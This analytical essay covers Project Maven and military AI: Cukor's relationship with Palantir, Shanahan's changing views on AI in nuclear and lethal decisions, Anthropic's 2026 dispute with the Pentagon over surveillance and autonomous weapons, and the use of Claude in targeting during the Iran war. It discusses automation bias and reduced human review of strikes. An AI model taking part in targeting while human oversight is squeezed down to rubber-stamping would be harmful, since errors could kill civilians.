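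### Did Cukor favor Palantir?

Some people accused Cukor of giving Palantir special treatment during the trial and helping it win more contracts. Cukor strongly denies this, and Manson understands that no complaint was ever upheld. She says that, in his view, he simply believed in the technology.

She did establish that he always expected Palantir to win, because he thought it was the best, and that he spent hours at its offices on Friday nights while colleagues who had come with him missed their trains. The long hours alone do not prove much, since he worked like that on everything. But a rival company would have had grounds to complain if it had learned that the man judging the competition spent his Friday evenings with Palantir.

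The most detailed account of the investigations into Cukor is by Sankar and Hart, who both work for Palantir, the company he was accused of helping. They write that people complained about him anonymously for nearly all of his time at Maven. One complaint was a five-page letter to his boss, the under secretary. It alleged that he kept bags of government money at home and bought expensive cars with it, that his contracts were illegal, that he was arranging a comfortable job for himself after Maven, and that he was hiding a family of foreigners in his basement. Sankar and Hart trace the last allegation to his legal sponsorship of foreign mathematicians who wanted to immigrate.

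By Sankar and Hart's account, an Army officer investigated and found only that Cukor did not enforce respect for rank, which Cukor cheerfully admits. He told them he had "some very strong captains" who would tell off a colonel or a general who was wrong. The officer passed the allegations about money and smuggling to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. Its investigator visited Cukor's house, a 1,400-square-foot home for a family of six with some high-mileage cars outside, and found nothing. Critics then tried and failed to have him retired one rank down, as a lieutenant colonel. Sankar and Hart say the complaints ended any chance he had of promotion.

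Much of this may well be true, and the wilder allegations look absurd. But the story comes from Cukor and a company that owes him a great deal, and the authors blame the complaints on personal vendettas and a bureaucracy they compare to the Soviet Union. The charges they list from the letter do not include favoring Palantir, the charge that matters most here.

They also treat the 2022 evaluation of Maven's contracts as clearing his name, but it cannot do that because the Department of Defense Inspector General examined how officials managed contracts after signing them, not how they chose the companies. *Evaluation of the Contract Administration and Oversight for Project Maven* (2020), the notice that opened the work, proposed to examine how three contracting and research offices had overseen the contracts. The final version also covered Cukor's team, and since the chief of Maven was technical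 monitor on every contract in it, the good marks for supervision are partly his. The five awards it examined went to ECS Federal, MORSE Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University. Palantir may have worked under one of them as a subcontractor, but the evaluation did not look at the trial that Palantir won.

Cukor probably did favor Palantir, in that he had made up his mind about the product before the contest started. No public evidence shows that he broke a rule to help it. The later success of the Maven Smart System suggests that he chose well, but it doesn't show whether the other competitors had a fair chance. As for the comfortable job, he went to a bank, and his joint venture with Palantir came more than three years after he left Maven.

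### Google changes its mind

In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons, less than seven years after making it. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were seeking defense work, and many of the people who had worked on Maven were back at the Pentagon, pushing it to adopt AI faster. In 2026 Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms, a dispute that Shanahan compared with the one over Maven. Google was among the companies more willing to accept the terms.

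By the time Google returned, its competitors had gone into military work and the protests had mostly died down. Shanahan had said in 2019 that the two sides needed to be more open with each other, but greater openness does not seem to have brought Google back, since Maven was by then harder for outsiders to examine than it had been in 2018.

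## What they say about AI in war now

In 2017 Shanahan wanted AI in every new weapon system, but he distinguished between the steps of a military decision, which planners often list as observe, orient, decide and act. He told OTH that AI should get a commander through the first two faster. The last two might or might not speed up, and he wanted to keep that choice: "let me decide how fast we want to move."

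In September 2019, Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), told a conference at Georgetown University that nobody was keener to bring AI into the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause". That area was nuclear command and control, the people and equipment through which a president would order a nuclear strike. An article had recently proposed an American version of the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching automatically if an attack wiped out the country's leaders. Shanahan rejected the idea, saying "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

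Shanahan had doubts about using AI in nuclear launches. He called a launch "the ultimate human decision", an objection that would apply however good AI became, but he also cited "the immaturity of technology today", which might not last. He had fewer doubts about other weapons, where a person would decide to use lethal force and AI would help to apply it. He disliked the phrase "arms control" because AI was largely a commercial technology, and he preferred to start with international norms.

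He also wanted to hire an expert in technical standards and ethics to check that the JAIC's algorithms followed its rules. He thought the "deeper philosophical questions" could wait for outside help, because his job was to get things into the field. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI and had the JAIC coordinate their use. One requires the department to give each AI system well-defined uses and test it for those. A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude fits that principle badly because it can attempt almost any task involving documents, so nobody can list its uses in advance.

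After Shanahan retired, language models became his main worry. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, called them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for critical tasks such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. He thought machines with launch authority were easier to deal with than indirect uses of AI, since everyone understands the danger and governments can ban them. An analyst might use a language model to summarize conventional forces, and that summary could then pass unlabeled into a broader assessment and on into nuclear planning. People under pressure tend to trust machines too much, so an early error may reach a president as settled fact. Shanahan included Maven's own computer vision among the systems that could feed such errors, and he wanted analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

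### Anthropic's two limits

Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System since July 2025, according to GZERO Media (2026). Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

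*Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) described the threats that followed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, and the company had until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to give in. Otherwise it could lose its contract and be designated a supply-chain risk, which bars or limits the use of a company's products in defense work. Officials also raised the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that could give the military wider power over Claude without the company's consent. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the designation treated Claude as a danger and the Act treated it as essential.

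Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department wanted neither of the disputed uses. He wrote that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons "without human involvement". This did not answer Amodei's point, made in the statement reprinted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A contract for all lawful uses would allow such surveillance.

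His objection to the weapons was more limited. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help with research. Anthropic had even applied to a Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, Manson told Hendrix, though the Pentagon did not select it.

The Pentagon's argument about control was better. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that the military could not trust a system "a private company can switch off at any moment". Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that defense leaders were alarmed to realize how much they depended on Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, traced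 the dispute to a discussion of Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system. He came to see the company's limits as an irrational obstacle.

Requiring a person to approve every shot is hardest to justify in missile defense, because there may be no time. But missile defense is a weak argument for putting Claude in the weapon. As *Anthropic and the DoW* argues, a language model is too slow and imprecise to guide an interceptor, and the military already has specialized programs for that.

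### Shanahan's post

Shanahan posted his view on LinkedIn on February 26, and Gary Marcus reprinted it with his permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan wrote that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side because he had been "square in the middle of Project Maven & Google", but that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google in 2018. He said Anthropic was "not trying to play cute" and wanted to help the government, which it was already doing, including on classified work.

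He called both limits reasonable and said "No thanks" to mass surveillance of Americans. He said no language model "in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". He added that the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons would not allow it without enough human oversight, "at least in theory".

He thought the punishments were worse than the demand. He called the supply-chain designation "laughable" and the use of the Defense Production Act against the company's will "bizarre". He thought the two sides should have settled the matter quietly, and couldn't understand how they had come to disagree so badly about the terms of use. "Something went very wrong during the rush to roll out the models," he wrote. He wanted government and industry, with help from universities, to work out rules for every company's models.

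The case for common rules is stronger than he made it in a short post. A limit in one company's contract does little if the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, and xAI had already accepted "all lawful use". OpenAI's chief executive said his company shared Anthropic's limits but still wanted a deal. Manson also told Hendrix that no company can fully see how the military uses its tools on classified networks. Anthropic might therefore never learn whether the military had kept to a limit in its contract.

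Shanahan warned in the post that the leading models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" and that over-reliance on them was "a recipe for catastrophe". He also wrote that removing Claude would damage the Maven Smart System, which no other system matched for reach across the military. These claims are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if Claude is useful for work that people check. If losing Claude would damage the system, the system already relies on it a good deal, and Shanahan did not say how much reliance would be too much.

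### The designation in court

Hegseth went ahead with the designation. Anthropic sued on March 9 and called the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Later that month a federal judge halted the designation and wrote that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", Albergotti reported. The judge described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

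Amodei had promised in his February statement to help the department move to another supplier without disrupting its operations. Dropping Claude would also have addressed Lewin's worry that a company could switch a system off. But the judge's order was only a preliminary win for Anthropic, and the case was still going on in April, when Manson spoke to Hendrix.

### Did Shanahan change his mind?

He probably did not change his mind about AI in weapons. His 2017 wish would cover a missile that uses computer vision to track a ship after a person has chosen to hit it. It does not require a language model that picks the ship, let alone one that picks a person to kill. Someone can want computer vision for tracking in every weapon without wanting a language model to pick targets for any of them.

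His objection in 2026 was also narrower than the headlines suggested, since he ruled out only language models in their current form. His post does not rule out a fully autonomous drone that uses computer vision alone to find and attack a type of vehicle. In 2017 he had expected teams of people and machines to lead to machines working with other machines "as we progress down this path toward autonomy". Like Amodei's, his objection to autonomous weapons is about reliability, so a reliable enough model would remove it.

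He objects on principle to the surveillance of Americans, which better software would only make more effective, and to a nuclear launch without a human decision. In his 2025 essay he wrote that machines cannot replicate moral judgment and that the launch decision must remain human. He had once called the term "arms control" unhelpful, but by then he welcomed the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep AI out of launch decisions, and he listed arms control talks among the places to take it further.

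The biggest change was in Shanahan's attitude to a company that refuses the Pentagon something. His explanation, that Anthropic was staying and Google was leaving, is a good one. Google's protesters objected to "the business of war", while Anthropic objected to two uses within it. But Shanahan shared both of Anthropic's objections, which made it easy for him to sympathize. We do not know what he would say if a company withheld a tool that he thought was ready.

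His preference for settling disputes quietly also fits poorly with his 2019 view that a lack of transparency was to blame for the trouble with Google. He may have meant openness between the two parties, but the public learned what Anthropic had refused, and why, only because the argument didn't stay private.

### Cukor after Minab

The war on Iran began on February 28, two days after Shanahan's post. On its first day, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, near a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, killing civilians, including children. Albergotti put the death toll at more than 160.

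"There's going to be an adjudication, a review," Cukor told Albergotti in an interview in late March. The question he posed for it was "Where does the human belong in this process?" Maven was almost nine years old by then, and Cukor, who had run it for more than four years, treated its central question as open. He also left the question of blame to an inquiry after the event.

Cukor had faced a version of this question long before. In a tense meeting, Trey Whitworth, who later ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked him what would happen "after the bad drop", when Congress held a hearing and wanted answers. Hvylya's *From skeptic to true believer*, which retells the episode from Manson's reporting, adds that Whitworth still considered Maven overhyped and reckless in 2022. He changed his mind after seeing how easily it fitted into combat scenarios, which was a good reason to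 think Maven useful but did not answer his question to Cukor.

AI's part in the Minab strike is still unclear. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says outdated intelligence that missed the school is the more likely cause. It considers AI an unlikely one because people had checked the strike against satellite imagery. In late March, Cukor was still expecting a review.

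Outdated intelligence and AI could both have contributed to the strike. An old record could have led to it without any software. But software could also have moved that record up a list of targets, or produced so many targets that nobody had time to look for a newer picture. To determine what happened, investigators would need to know what put the school's location on the list, how old the imagery was and how long the reviewers spent on it. Some of this may be recorded. Supporters of the Maven Smart System told Manson that it tags every piece of data and so makes decisions easier to trace.

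Cukor also told Manson that targeting was never the only purpose. He said AI would help a military with the questions it should ask beforehand and with making sure it was ready. Maven's use in Ukraine gives this some support. There, it drew on social media to assess whether local people were losing the will to fight Russia. Manson told Hendrix the aim was to help decide where support and scarce troops would do the most good.

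The public evidence from Iran is nearly all about targets. By early April US forces had hit more than 12,000, and Manson observed that the United States had still not achieved its stated aims. She quoted former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. Cukor could fairly reply that commanders had not asked the software the right questions, but it is much easier to use a targeting system to find another target than to judge whether the war is working.

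In May, Cukor wrote about human checks again, this time in companies. In *Fortune*, he told executives to ask which decisions they could automate and "Which reviews can be eliminated?" He said that Maven had succeeded partly because "workflows were dismantled, not augmented", whereas Shanahan had described its purpose as augmenting the analyst. Cukor was not proposing to drop the checks before an air strike. But he offered Maven as the model, and the kind of approval step that wastes time in a bank may prevent a strike on a school in a war.

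### What is left for people to do

Manson found that the military's own description of targeting included six points where a person took part. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike. She reported this in 2023 and 2024, before Claude was added to the system, so people may have a smaller role now.

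Officers often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson thinks implies something closer to supervision. Shanahan's 2019 assurance that a person would make the final decision therefore went further than the policy.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign. They used Claude and the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets, according to The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds", as reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

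A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each could have had more attention than that, because planners can prepare targets before a war and many people can work at once. If 21 reviewers were on duty at all hours, they could give each target half an hour. The pace alone therefore doesn't show that the checks were hurried, and Manson cautions that it may not have been due to AI.

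Critics have other worries. Noah Sylvia, quoted in *AI at war in Iran* (2026) from RUSI, a British defense think tank, said the faster tempo put commanders under pressure to create targets more quickly. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* warns that reviewers may rely too much on the system, the automation bias that Shanahan had described in the association's magazine six months earlier. In an interview with Manson, GZERO Media described operators clicking through AI recommendations with little ability to question them. A RUSI commentary goes furthest, claiming that human deliberation had shrunk "to the vanishing point". That claim is too strong without figures for the time spent on each target.

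The most worrying number comes from GZERO Media, which reported that language models let the military process five times as many targets a day. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a fifth as much attention. Shanahan had hoped in 2017 that faster observation would give commanders more time to decide, but they can also use that time for more targets. The military has not published how long its reviewers take or how many sources they check.
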